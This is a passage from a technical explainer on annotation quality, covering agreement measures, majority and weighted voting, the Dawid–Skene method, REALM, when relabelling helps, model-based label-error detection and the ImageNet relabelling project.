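Two raters checked each question-answer pair in *BanTMedQA* (2026), a Bangla medical dataset, and each accepted 95.0% of them. Their raw agreement was 0.904, but chance alone would have produced 0.905, so kappa was −0.011. These figures imply that each rater rejected about 50 of every 1,000 pairs, but that both rejected the same pair only about twice. The team cautiously kept only the pairs that both raters had accepted. But because the raters' rejections overlapped so little, there may be other faulty pairs that neither of them noticed.

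*BanTMedQA* also reports *Gwet's AC1*, which estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, the estimate is $P_e = 2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of items that the labellers put in one of the two categories. AC1 for the same data is 0.894. AC1 is steadier than kappa when one label is rare, but it isn't necessarily a better guide. For the forum, AC1 is 0.66 in the heated thread and 0.75 in the quiet one, whereas a moderation team would want the quiet thread to score lower, because A and B hardly ever agree there on what is harmful.

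Reporting agreement on each label separately is more informative. In the heated thread, A and B used "harmful" 60 times in total, and 40 of those labels (67%) matched the other person's. In the quiet thread, they used it 24 times, and 4 of those labels (17%) matched.

A low kappa on a rare label can have several causes. *Exposía* (2026), which covers the assessment of research proposals and peer feedback, found that a few rare penalties on different items could push agreement to zero or below. But it traced other low values to unclear scoring criteria, so a team has to read the disputed items before attributing a low kappa to the label's rarity.

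### More labellers, missing labels and scales

Cohen's kappa only works for two labellers. *Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to three or more by calculating, for each item, the share of pairs of labellers who agree. An item scores 1 if all three forum labellers agree and 1/3 if they split two to one, because then only one of the three pairs agrees.

In the forum's full file, A, B and C agreed on 850 comments and split on 150, so average agreement is (850 + 50) ÷ 1,000 = 0.90. They used "harmful" for 610 of their 3,000 labels, or 20.3%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.203² + 0.797² ≈ 0.68, and Fleiss' kappa is about 0.69.

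That agreement figure looks respectable, but it combines labels made under two versions of the guideline. The team should calculate it separately for comments labelled only under version 1, only under version 2, and under both. If agreement is lower only in the mixed group, the change of guideline is the likely cause.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

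where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of labellers and with items that some of them skipped. It can also treat some disagreements as worse than others, so that on a five-point scale, 4 against 5 counts for less than 1 against 5. Markiewicz and colleagues used it to compare sets of persuasion techniques. If one labeller marks flattery and guilt and another marks only flattery, they share one technique out of two, which counts as half a disagreement. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes the main alternative, which is to treat each technique as a separate yes-or-no question and combine the results.

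*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains which agreement measure suits which task. The table covers the most relevant measures and adds the forum's experience with AC1.

| Measure | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | As a first look, next to another measure | High whenever one label dominates |
| Cohen's kappa | Two people label every item, and the categories have no order | Unstable when a label is rare |
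| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more people, with the same number of labels for every item | Unstable when a label is rare |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Some labels are missing, or some disagreements are worse than others | Depends on how the team scores partial disagreement |
| Gwet's AC1 | One label dominates, and the team reports kappa too | Can be high when labellers never agree on the rare label |

Many papers describe these figures with words such as "moderate" or "substantial", using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. James notes that not all researchers accept its thresholds, and recommends reporting confidence intervals, which can be wide. With 100 comments, an approximate 95% interval for kappa runs from 0.34 to 0.71 in the heated thread and from −0.17 to 0.27 in the quiet one.

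A single figure for a whole group can also hide where the disagreement comes from. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) added a new labeller in its third round, and exact agreement fell to 39%. AC1 between the newcomer and the two returning labellers was 0.08 and 0.11. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the others found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Given those gaps, the newcomer could have agreed with them on at most 63% and 58% of items. The pairwise figures show which labeller differs from the rest, but not whether that labeller is wrong, since the newcomer may have noticed stigma that the others missed.

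### What agreement doesn't measure

In the heated thread, A and B agreed on 80 comments and disagreed on 20. On each of the 20, exactly one of them is right. If they are also right on all 80 of the others, their average accuracy is 90%, and if they are wrong on all 80, it is 10%. Their agreement therefore limits how accurate they can be on average, but it guarantees very little accuracy. James describes this as the difference between reliability (consistency) and validity (whether the labels measure what they should).

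Agreement doesn't show that labellers had the same reasons either, as with B's and C's matching labels on comment 412. It can even come from a shared shortcut. In an example from Chew and colleagues, people judging whether one sentence follows from another rely too much on how many words the two share.

Agreement is a poor target, though a low figure is a useful warning. Munir and colleagues object that a team can raise kappa or alpha by removing the people who dissent. The stigma project could have done so by dropping its newcomer, whether or not the newcomer was right.

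### Asking the same person twice

Having people label the same comments twice helps to separate random slips from steady differences between labellers. Suppose a labeller slips at random on 10% of comments. They will give a comment the same label twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Two labellers with this slip rate and a shared standard will also agree with each other 82% of the time. If each repeats 82% of their own labels but they agree with each other on only 65%, slips can't explain the difference, and the two probably read the rule differently.

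In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original, though two ratings picked at random from the five would be that close 52% of the time. But between people, alpha was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning, 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.61 for similarity of form.

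A careful reader can be consistent in one part of a task but not in another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels for its role in the story. When the expert repeated the work months later, the boundaries were in much the same places but many labels had changed. They changed in a regular way, with much the same sequence of labels starting one step earlier or later. A single consistency score for the whole task would have missed this, although the result comes from one reader and three texts and may not be typical.

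One labeller's consistency doesn't show that others would agree. *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a project on the grammar of medieval Latin documents, had a single labeller, who gave repeated word sequences the same analysis 99% to 100% of the time. The paper warns that another person might have applied the scheme differently, and that repeated phrases are the easiest to label consistently.

Consistency is therefore a risky basis for deciding which labellers to trust. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that scores labellers on a mixture of self-agreement and agreement with others. A labeller who repeatedly makes the same misreading scores well on self-agreement, and also on agreement with others if colleagues share the misreading.

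### When voting helps

Voting works well when labellers are about equally good and make their mistakes independently. If three people are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right when all three are or when exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4\%.$$

If five people each choose the correct one of two labels 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, no matter how many people vote. If their mistakes are independent but each person is right less than half the time, the majority is right less often than a single person.

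Voting can also waste a good labeller. Suppose A is right 95% of the time and B and C 60%. When A is right, the majority is right unless both B and C are wrong. When A is wrong, both of them have to be right:

$$0.95 \times (1 - 0.4^2) + 0.05 \times 0.6^2 = 81.6\%.$$

The team would do better to use A's labels alone. Adding B's and C's labels would help only if A were right less than about 69% of the time.

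A weighted vote avoids this problem. If the labellers' mistakes are independent, the right weight for someone with accuracy $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.94 for A and 0.41 each for B and C. A then outvotes the other two together, and the result is right 95% of the time. However, the team has to know the accuracies first.

More votes make the combined label more stable. *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of texts in 28 languages labelled for emotion, measures this by randomly splitting each item's labels into two halves, checking whether both halves produce the same result, and repeating this 1,000 times. The resulting score tends to rise as a project adds labellers, whereas agreement between individuals doesn't depend on how many there are. A high score means that another group of similar people would probably give the same answer, though that answer could still be wrong.

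### The Dawid–Skene method

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a way to estimate each person's accuracy when nobody knows the true answers. The paper deals with errors in patient records, but the method works for any set of categories.

It gives each labeller a table of error rates. In the example above, A's table would be:

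| True label | A says harmful | A says not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95% | 5% |
| Not harmful | 5% | 95% |

The two rows don't have to mirror each other. Someone might miss half of all harmful comments but almost never flag a harmless one.

If the team knew these tables, and knew how common each true label was, it could work out the probability of each true label for any comment. Write $\pi_k$ for the share of comments whose true label is $k$, and $\theta_{j,k,l}$ for the probability that labeller $j$ gives label $l$ when the truth is $k$. Then, for a comment $i$ on which labeller $j$ gave the label $y_{ij}$,

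$$p_{ik} \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}.$$

Suppose 30% of comments are harmful, A is right 95% of the time, and B and C are each right 60% of the time. Only A says that a particular comment is harmful. If it is harmful, A is right and the other two are wrong, and if it isn't, the reverse is true:

- harmful: 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.0456
- not harmful: 0.70 × 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.0126

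The probability that it is harmful is 0.0456 ÷ (0.0456 + 0.0126), or 78%, although a majority vote would call it harmless.

In practice the team doesn't know the tables, so the method guesses them and improves the guess. It can start with each comment's vote shares as rough probabilities. From these it estimates the tables and the share of each true label:

$$\theta_{j,k,l} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=l} p_{ik}}{\sum_i p_{ik}}, \qquad \pi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{ik}.$$

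A comment with a 78% probability of being harmful counts as 0.78 of a harmful comment that A got right and 0.22 of a harmless one that A got wrong. The method uses the new tables to recalculate every comment's probabilities, then uses those probabilities to recalculate the tables, and repeats until the numbers barely change. In their abstract, Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure".

It may seem impossible to learn anyone's accuracy this way, but a simplified case shows how it works. Assume that each person is equally accurate on both labels, and write $d = 2p - 1$, so that a guesser has $d = 0$ and a perfect labeller has $d = 1$. Two people who err independently agree with probability $(1 + d_1 d_2)/2$. In the example, A agrees with B on 59% of comments and with C on 59%, while B and C agree on only 52%. The products $d_A d_B$, $d_A d_C$ and $d_B d_C$ are therefore 0.18, 0.18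 and 0.04, and

$$d_A^2 = \frac{0.18 \times 0.18}{0.04} = 0.81.$$

So $d_A$ is 0.9 and A's accuracy is 95%. We can estimate this without any true labels because A agrees with each of the other two labellers more often than they agree with each other.

This needs at least three labellers. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that three are enough for two-category tasks if their labels carry some information and their mistakes are independent given the true label. The team also has to assume that the labellers are mostly better than chance. Otherwise, the same data would also fit if "harmful" and "not harmful" were swapped and A was wrong 95% of the time. Even when these conditions hold, the repeated updates can settle on an answer that isn't the best one.

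Accuracy is also hard to estimate for labellers who have labelled few items. Someone who has seen five harmful comments and called all five harmful gets an estimated accuracy of 100% on harmful comments. In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) avoid such extremes by adding about eight imaginary earlier labels for each true category, 60% of them correct. If the five true labels were known, the estimate would become (5 + 4.8) ÷ (5 + 8), or about 75%. They also describe a hierarchical version, which uses the whole group's performance to stabilise each labeller's estimates.

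Dawid–Skene can beat voting by a wide margin when labellers are better at recognising one category than the other. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it with simulated labellers who missed positive items more often than they raised false alarms. With three labels per item, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for both a majority vote and a vote weighted by overall reliability. When no simulated labellers were worse than chance, it led by only 3.0 to 3.5 points. The tests varied how labellers erred but not whether they misread the same items, and the method is weakest when they do.

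### When labellers share a mistake

Suppose that B and C still have an accuracy of 60%, but have both misread the guideline and now give the same label on 95% of comments. A is still right 95% of the time and still agrees with each of them on 59% of comments. The three products are now 0.18, 0.18 and 0.90, so the same calculation gives

$$d_A^2 = \frac{0.18 \times 0.18}{0.90} = 0.036, \qquad d_B^2 = d_C^2 = \frac{0.18 \times 0.90}{0.18} = 0.90.$$

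This puts A's accuracy at 59% and B's and C's at 97%. A, the best labeller, now looks like the worst because the method treats agreement between B and C as evidence that both are right. If those estimates were true and everyone worked independently, the three agreement rates would be exactly the same. More labels from the same three people will only make the wrong estimates more precise.

Repeat labels can distort the method's results in the same way. The version that Pullin and colleagues describe treats a second label from the same person on the same item as independent evidence. That is reasonable for random slips, but a person who has misread the rule will repeat the mistake.

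Shared mistakes can distort the combined result even if the team knows each labeller's accuracy. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI judges, two of which share much of their training data and prompt wording. A method that treats their votes as independent picks the wrong label, even with the correct accuracy for each judge. Treating the votes as independent would cause a smaller error on the forum comment that only A called harmful. If C always copied B, their two votes should count as one, and the probability of "harmful" would be 84% instead of 78%. The paper proposes a model that includes the links between judges, but this requires estimating more quantities.

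*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used Dawid–Skene to estimate an upper limit on how often two language models would agree on a false claim, and found that this limit could fall below the measured rate. The paper concludes that estimates based on agreement can't replace checked labels.

Hard items also make people err together. A sarcastic comment may fool all three labellers even if they have never discussed the guideline. A successor to Dawid–Skene called GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, therefore gives each item a difficulty as well as each labeller an ability. The probability of a correct label is

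$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\beta}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the labeller's ability and $\beta$ is how easy the item is. Someone with an ability of 2 is right 95% of the time on an item with an ease of 1.5, but only 55% of the time on one with an ease of 0.1. This helps with items that reduce everyone to guessing. It doesn't help with items that most people confidently get wrong, because those look easy.

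### What a few checked items repair

The usual remedy is to have someone outside the group label a small random sample without seeing the existing labels. For the forum, this person should know both the game and the current guideline. In a sample of 50 comments, A would match the checker on about 47, and B and C on about 30 each. The 95% intervals are roughly 84% to 98% for A and 46% to 72% for B, which is enough to overturn the earlier estimates.

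The sample also shows that B and C share a misreading. Two independent labellers who are each 60% accurate should agree on 52% of comments, but B and C agree on 95%. When two people agree much more often than independent labellers with their measured accuracy would, the team should count them as a single vote and look for the sentence they misread.

Projects use checked items in different ways. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two labellers, both language models, so the labels alone could not determine their accuracy. The team used 400 human labels to set the starting values for Dawid–Skene, and the final estimates probably depend heavily on them. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset of videos with sound, kept the labels of its checked items fixed throughout the calculation and used them to set each labeller's initial error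 table. It also assumed that its in-house experts were accurate, crediting them in advance with the equivalent of 50 correct labels.

Fixing a few labels may not be enough. If the forum fixes the labels on 50 comments out of 1,000, B and C will still agree almost perfectly on the other 950, which may pull the estimates back towards them. In that case, the team should use the accuracies measured on the 50 comments and stop the method from changing them.

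If 30% of comments are harmful, only about 15 of the 50 checked comments will be, so the team will know little about how often each person misses harmful comments. The checker can also be wrong, and a perfect labeller would score only 90% against a checker who errs on one comment in ten. The team can use the sample to estimate roughly how often unanimous labels are wrong, but can't tell from it which unanimous labels are wrong among the other 950 comments.

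### When there may be no single right answer

Dawid–Skene assumes that every item has one true label, so it counts a defensible minority view as a mistake. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) tested it on two sets of safety ratings in which the researchers wanted to preserve disagreement. The method treated legitimate minority answers as signs of incompetence and concentrated the probability on "unsafe". Munir and colleagues call this way of thinking the "noisy sensor" fallacy because it treats people as faulty instruments all measuring the same thing.

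Jury learning requires developers to choose explicitly which groups of people a model should represent and in what proportions. In one study, changing the make-up of the jury altered 14% of toxicity classifications.

Chew and colleagues propose a test of whether a task has one shared truth. They applied it to VariErr, in which four labellers explained their labels for 500 pairs of sentences and later judged their own and one another's explanations. If these judgements differ mainly because some items are hard, a single truth is plausible. If the differences come mainly from particular people, or from pairs who regularly accept or reject each other's reasoning, there may be several consistent points of view.

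| Source of differences | Variance |
|---|---|
| Who judged the explanation | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| The particular pair of writer and judge | 0.23 |
| Who wrote the explanation | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits individual truths better than a shared one, but the table only partly supports this conclusion. The largest figure could mean that some judges were stricter than others, and the variance between pairs, which they regard as the characteristic sign of different viewpoints, is only a quarter of the variance between items. With four people, any estimate of how much people differ is also rough. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that stable patterns between pairs could come from shared shortcuts or unequal expertise, so the test can't replace asking labellers for their reasons.

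### Learning accuracy while training the model

The methods above settle the labels before training a model, and they need several labels per item, which many projects can't afford. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) estimates each labeller's reliability while training a language model on the labels.

For an item with $K$ possible labels, REALM assumes that labeller $i$ gives the label $y$ with probability

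$$\beta_i \times m_y + (1 - \beta_i) \times \frac{1}{K},$$

where $m_y$ is the probability that the model itself gives to $y$, and $\beta_i$ is the trust in that labeller, from 0 to 1. A labeller with $\beta = 1$ answers as the model predicts, and one with $\beta = 0$ guesses. Training adjusts the model and all the $\beta$ values together to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

Suppose the model gives a labeller's choice on a two-option task a 20% probability. If $\beta$ is 0.9, the label gets 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.05), or 78%, of its usual weight. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it gets about 4%. The model can weight labels this way even when each item has only one, because it learns from similar items that other people labelled.

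Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four datasets with labels from real people. The table shows the percentage of test items that the medium-sized model got right.

| Dataset | One label per item: ordinary training | One label per item: REALM | All labels: majority vote | All labels: Dawid–Skene | All labels: REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.7 | 92.4 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
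| Toxicity | 63.7 | 67.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| Film reviews | 84.2 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| Emotions | 62.1 | 62.5 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 |

REALM's largest gain was 7.7 points, on personal attacks with one label per item. With all the labels, it beat the best alternative on the first three datasets by only 0.7 to 2.3 points, including the results for a larger model. It made practically no difference on the emotions dataset, as one would expect, because trained raters of similar quality had labelled the data and there were no poor labellers to discount.

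The first three datasets were unusually favourable to REALM because the team had picked the workers who agreed most and least with the reference labels, such as the top 150 and bottom 150 of the 4,048 people who labelled personal attacks. Gains would probably be smaller with an ordinary group that included many middling workers.

The team also ran simulations with three labellers whose accuracy it controlled. On four tasks with three to five options, REALM estimated $\beta$ at between 0.81 and 0.99 for labellers with 90% accuracy. On a two-option task about everyday physical reasoning, its estimates for labellers with the same accuracy were only 0.28 to 0.44. Under REALM's formula, the correct value for that task is 0.80, because a labeller with $\beta = 0.8$ knows the answer 80% of the time and guesses correctly another 10% of the time. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that trusted and untrusted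 labellers are hardest to tell apart when there are only two options.

Part of the difficulty may come from the test setup. REALM describes labellers with 10% accuracy as near-random, but on a two-option task they would be wrong 90% of the time, and REALM can't represent anyone who does worse than guessing. Weak estimates don't necessarily prevent better training, though, since the 7.7-point gain was also on a two-option task. A project should use the $\beta$ values to rank labellers, not report them as accuracies.

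In further simulations, every item was labelled by one good labeller and two who were right only 10% of the time. On all five tasks, models trained on Dawid–Skene labels did worse than models trained on majority-vote labels. On one four-option task they scored 19.4%, compared with 43.0% for the majority vote and 56.6% for REALM. So Dawid–Skene can fail when most labellers are usually wrong, even if they don't share a misreading.

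None of these simulations had several labellers misread the same kind of item, as B and C do on the forum. REALM could be just as vulnerable to that, because a model can learn a consistent misreading from the text as easily as it learns the intended rule. It would then lower its estimate of A's accuracy, because A's labels keep disagreeing with its predictions. The tests also used models with at most 780 million parameters, which is very small for 2026, and the team has not checked whether larger models would benefit as much.

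## Choosing which points to relabel and checking the result

Relabelling replaces one fallible judgement with another, so it can add errors as well as remove them. Suppose a team selects a batch of comments in which a share $f$ of the labels is wrong, and a relabeller gets each comment right with probability $q$. If each comment is either "harmful" or "not harmful", the relabeller corrects a share $fq$ of the batch and spoils a share $(1-f)(1-q)$ that was right before. The net correction per item is

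$$fq - (1-f)(1-q) = f + q - 1.$$

Relabelling therefore helps only when $f$ is greater than $1-q$, that is, when the old labels are wrong more often than the relabeller is. The formula also works with more than two options, although some wrong labels then change to different wrong labels. Here is the result for 100 comments.

| Batch | $f$ | $q$ | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
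| Selected as doubtful | 0.50 | 0.9 | 45 | 5 | 40 fewer errors |
| Selected as doubtful | 0.50 | 0.7 | 35 | 15 | 20 fewer errors |
| Picked at random | 0.08 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 2 more errors |

In the last row, a relabeller who is right 90% of the time makes the data worse, because 92% of the old labels were already correct.

The formula assumes that $q$ is the same for items whose old label is right and items whose old label is wrong, which often isn't true. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, had a volunteer judge image labels, including some whose correctness was already known. The volunteer missed 4 of the 14 wrong labels but never rejected a right one, and was correct on 86% of these controls. In a dataset with 11% wrong labels, the formula with $q = 0.86$ predicts that relabelling would add 3 errors per 100 images. Using the two accuracies separately predicts that it would remove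 about 8. However, the 86% implies that only about 14 of the controls had right labels, and someone who wrongly rejects almost 20% of right labels could still judge 14 of them without a mistake. Such a relabeller would add many errors, so a project needs many more than 14 controls of each kind.

A team can also protect correct labels by changing a label only when two relabellers independently reject it. If both have a $q$ of 0.9, they correct 6.5 errors in the random batch and introduce 0.9, for a net gain of about 5.6. This costs twice as much, and it works less well if both relabellers make the same mistakes.

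### More labels or more items

Items on which labellers disagree are the obvious ones to relabel, but they are less rewarding than they look. If three equally accurate labellers err independently and split two to one, the odds that the majority is right are

$$p^2(1-p) : p(1-p)^2 = p : (1-p),$$

where $p$ is the accuracy of each labeller. The majority is therefore right with probability $p$, exactly as often as a single labeller. A fourth person of the same ability who overrules the vote gains nothing on average, because $f$ equals $1-q$. If the forum's three labellers were each 80% accurate, someone with 95% accuracy would remove about 22 errors from the 150 split comments. The forum team should therefore give them to someone who knows the game and the current guideline, not to the next available labeller.

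Collecting several labels per item also uses money that could buy new items. In *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008), a new training example costs $C_U + C_L$, where $C_U$ is the cost of obtaining and preparing the item and $C_L$ is the cost of a label. Another label for an existing item costs only $C_L$.

Suppose a team has £1,200, and each item costs 90p and each label 10p. It can buy 1,200 items with one label each or 1,000 items with three. If each labeller is right 70% of the time and a majority of three is right 78% of the time, buying three labels per item reduces the error rate from 30% to 22% but leaves the team with a sixth fewer items. If the items are free, as they almost are for a forum with a large archive, the same money buys 12,000 items with one label or 4,000 with three, and repeated labelling is much harder to justify.

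Sheng and colleagues compared relabelling items with labelling new ones on 12 datasets, hiding the true labels and generating new ones with a set chance of error. Relabelling often helped, but not always. If the labels were poor enough, it was sometimes the better choice even when unlabelled items were free. Choosing which items to relabel generally worked better than giving every item the same number of labels. For example, an item with two conflicting labels is a better candidate than one with a dozen identical labels.

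In these simulations, every item was equally likely to receive a wrong label. Real labellers make more mistakes on some items than on others, and looking for disagreement between them misses the mistakes they all make.

### Labels that a model rejects

A trained model can flag doubtful labels even when each item has only one label. The forum team could divide its 1,000 comments into five parts, train a model on four of them and apply it to the fifth, then repeat this until every comment has a prediction. Each prediction must come from a model that was not trained on that comment, because the model may otherwise have memorised a wrong label. If the model gives the stored label a probability of only 3%, the comment goes near the top of the review list.

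Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021, is a well-known method of this kind. Guo also cites a 2021 audit of ten test sets, in which Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller found that label errors can change the ranking of models.

A model's prediction may differ from a label because the label is wrong or because the item is hard. To find out how often each happens, Guo used the validation set of ImageNet, which has 50,000 images, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. People have relabelled the whole set twice, so Guo could check the original label of any image that the models got wrong. The table uses the newer relabelling. The last two columns follow from Guo's figures and the net-correction formula.

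| Images to relabel | Share of all images | Wrong labels among them | Share of all wrong labels found | Errors removed per 100 images if $q$ is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% | 100% | 1 |
| Those that one older classifier got wrong | about 25% | 28% | about 63% | 18 |
| Those that all 66 classifiers got wrong | 3.8% | 61% | about 21% | 51 |

The strictest selection wastes the least work but leaves about four fifths of the wrong labels in place. A team with a small budget might start there, but a team that needs a clean test set has to relabel many more points.

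Only 11% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong were simply hard, meaning that they had a correct label and a single object that no classifier named. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so the classifiers may have named one of the others. Guo also found that a much simpler method worked nearly as well. It ranks the images by the average probability that the classifiers gave to the stored label and takes the same number from the bottom. Of the images it selected, 58% had wrong labels.

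These percentages are only right if the relabelling is, and the relabellers in both projects worked with suggestions from models. If the suggestions swayed them, some labels were counted as wrong partly because models disagreed with them. The percentages also vary between datasets. In ImageNet-V2, a newer set of 10,000 images, 67% of the images that all 66 classifiers missed had wrong labels, whereas Guo's formula, fitted to ImageNet, predicted 46%. In ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong and that people then checked by hand, the volunteer found 10% wrong labels, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. A team therefore has to estimate $f$ from a sample of its own flagged items.

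Published tests can also make error detectors look better than they are. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four image datasets in which labellers draw boxes around objects such as cars and people. They then tested three published methods for finding errors in the original boxes. On every dataset, all three did worse than a simple list of the boxes that a detection model had drawn and the labellers had not, sorted by the model's confidence. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the list included 51% of the errors, and 38% of its entries were real errors. Earlier tests had mostly used artificial errors, which are evidently easier to find.

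### Language models as error detectors

A language model can check labels without being trained on the dataset. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2025), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues used this approach on four datasets that record whether a text is factually consistent with its source. They asked four language models to label each item, using four prompts per model, and averaged the probabilities. Their method flags items on which the models confidently prefer a different label, so the reviewer also gets a proposed correction. Earlier methods often flagged items on which a model was unsure of the stored label.

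The researchers took 160 items from each dataset. Two researchers independently relabelled every item on which the models disagreed with the stored label, without seeing the stored label or the models' answer, and then discussed their differences.

| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Wrong labels among the disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
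| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Fact checking | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The error rates are probably too low, because Nahum and colleagues treated a stored label as correct whenever the models agreed with it. Any mistake that labellers and models shared stayed in the data.

With two options, letting the models overwrite the labels without human review flips every flagged label, which corrects all the wrong ones and spoils all the right ones. The net correction per flagged label is $f - (1-f) = 2f - 1$, so flipping helps only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. Across the four datasets, about 46% were wrong, and flipping them all would have added 8 errors per 100 flagged labels. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the flagged labels were wrong, so flipping them would have removed at least 33 errors per 100.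 A human reviewer with a $q$ of 0.9 would do better in both cases, removing 36 and about 57 errors per 100.

The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024. Guo used two much newer ones, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted an image as mislabelled only if both rejected its label. On ImageNet images that classifiers had found difficult, 86% of their joint rejections were correct, and they found 68% of the wrong labels. On random ImageNet images, these figures fell to 68% and 47%. On ImageNet-A, they found only 1 of the about 14 wrong labels that the volunteer had found, so a good result on one set of items doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

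### The relabelling of ImageNet

Much work remains after a team has chosen which items to relabel. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, published in August 2026, describes the largest recent relabelling project, in which seven people relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They were not specialists in the subjects of the photographs, but the team trained them on classes chosen for their difficulty and let them start only once their practice work met a set standard.

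The team divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related ones, such as terriers or snakes, so that labellers didn't have to keep every class in mind. Before labelling a group, they looked through its images and wrote definitions based on what they saw, because many class names didn't fit the images. The class "tiger cat", for example, contained striped house cats, small wild cats and tigers. Labellers could look up species in a database of expert-verified photographs, and could mark an object "not sure" for later review. Someone traced one photograph, labelled as a Saharan horned viper, to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder", a similar-looking American snake.

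The team had expected to write the rules once, but had to revise them repeatedly during the work. At first, labellers had to mark every object they could find. Some objects were a few dozen pixels wide and recognisable only from their surroundings, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The team changed the rule to cover only objects that a viewer notices straight away. It also added marks for toys and drawings, reflections, and objects identifiable only by reading text in the picture. To check consistency, it gave several labellers the same images without telling them, and anyone who fell below the standard had to go back over their work.

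The team judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. It found that 33.3% of the images needed more than one label and that 3.8% showed nothing from the 1,000 classes. Four earlier relabelling projects reported much lower shares of images with several labels, between 11.0% and 21.6%. The original instruction to label everything partly explains the higher share.

The new labels raised the measured accuracy of every model, but by very different amounts.

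| Model | How it learned | Accuracy, old labels | Accuracy, new labels | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | general language model that accepts images | 70.95 | 77.04 | 6.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | general language model that accepts images | 72.54 | 77.64 | 5.10 |
| SigLIP | matching images with captions | 84.87 | 87.86 | 2.99 |
| EfficientNetV2 | ImageNet's own training labels | 87.07 | 88.23 | 1.16 |
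| EVA-02 | ImageNet's own training labels | 91.33 | 91.38 | 0.05 |

Part of each gain comes from more generous scoring, because a model is now marked correct for naming any of the labelled objects in an image. The difference between the models is more informative. Those trained on ImageNet's labels probably learned some of the same labelling patterns found in the old test labels, and lost credit for them when the test changed. On single-label images where the old and new labels conflict, EVA-02 gave the new label 36% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 46% of the time.

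The relabellers also made many mistakes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives interim results for 625 of the classes. Labellers rechecked the images whose original label they had rejected, and Kisel and colleagues analysed those where GPT-4o had disagreed with the correction. The labellers saw the original label, the first correction and the answers of two models, in random order and without knowing which was which. In about half of these cases (52.6% of those with one label and 49.5% of those with several), they accepted GPT-4o's answer, either alone or alongside their earlier labels.

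The first correction was completely wrong for 50.6% of the disputed images with one label. Even if every undisputed correction was right, about a quarter of all the single-label corrections on those images were wrong. These images were unusually hard, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole dataset, but they were also the images whose original labels the team had changed.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* concludes that people and models together produce better labels than either alone. The second review supports this, since labellers accepted many of GPT-4o's corrections and rejected about as many. But the same team decided each time which label was right, so an outside check would make the conclusion much stronger. The team has since begun another review of the whole set, using suggestions from newer models.

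### When corrections change a ranking

On the finished ImageNet labels, none of the ten models the team tested moved more than two places. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) found much larger changes in tests for systems that turn an ordinary question into SQL, the language of most databases. In these tests, the label is a query that a person has written as the correct answer.

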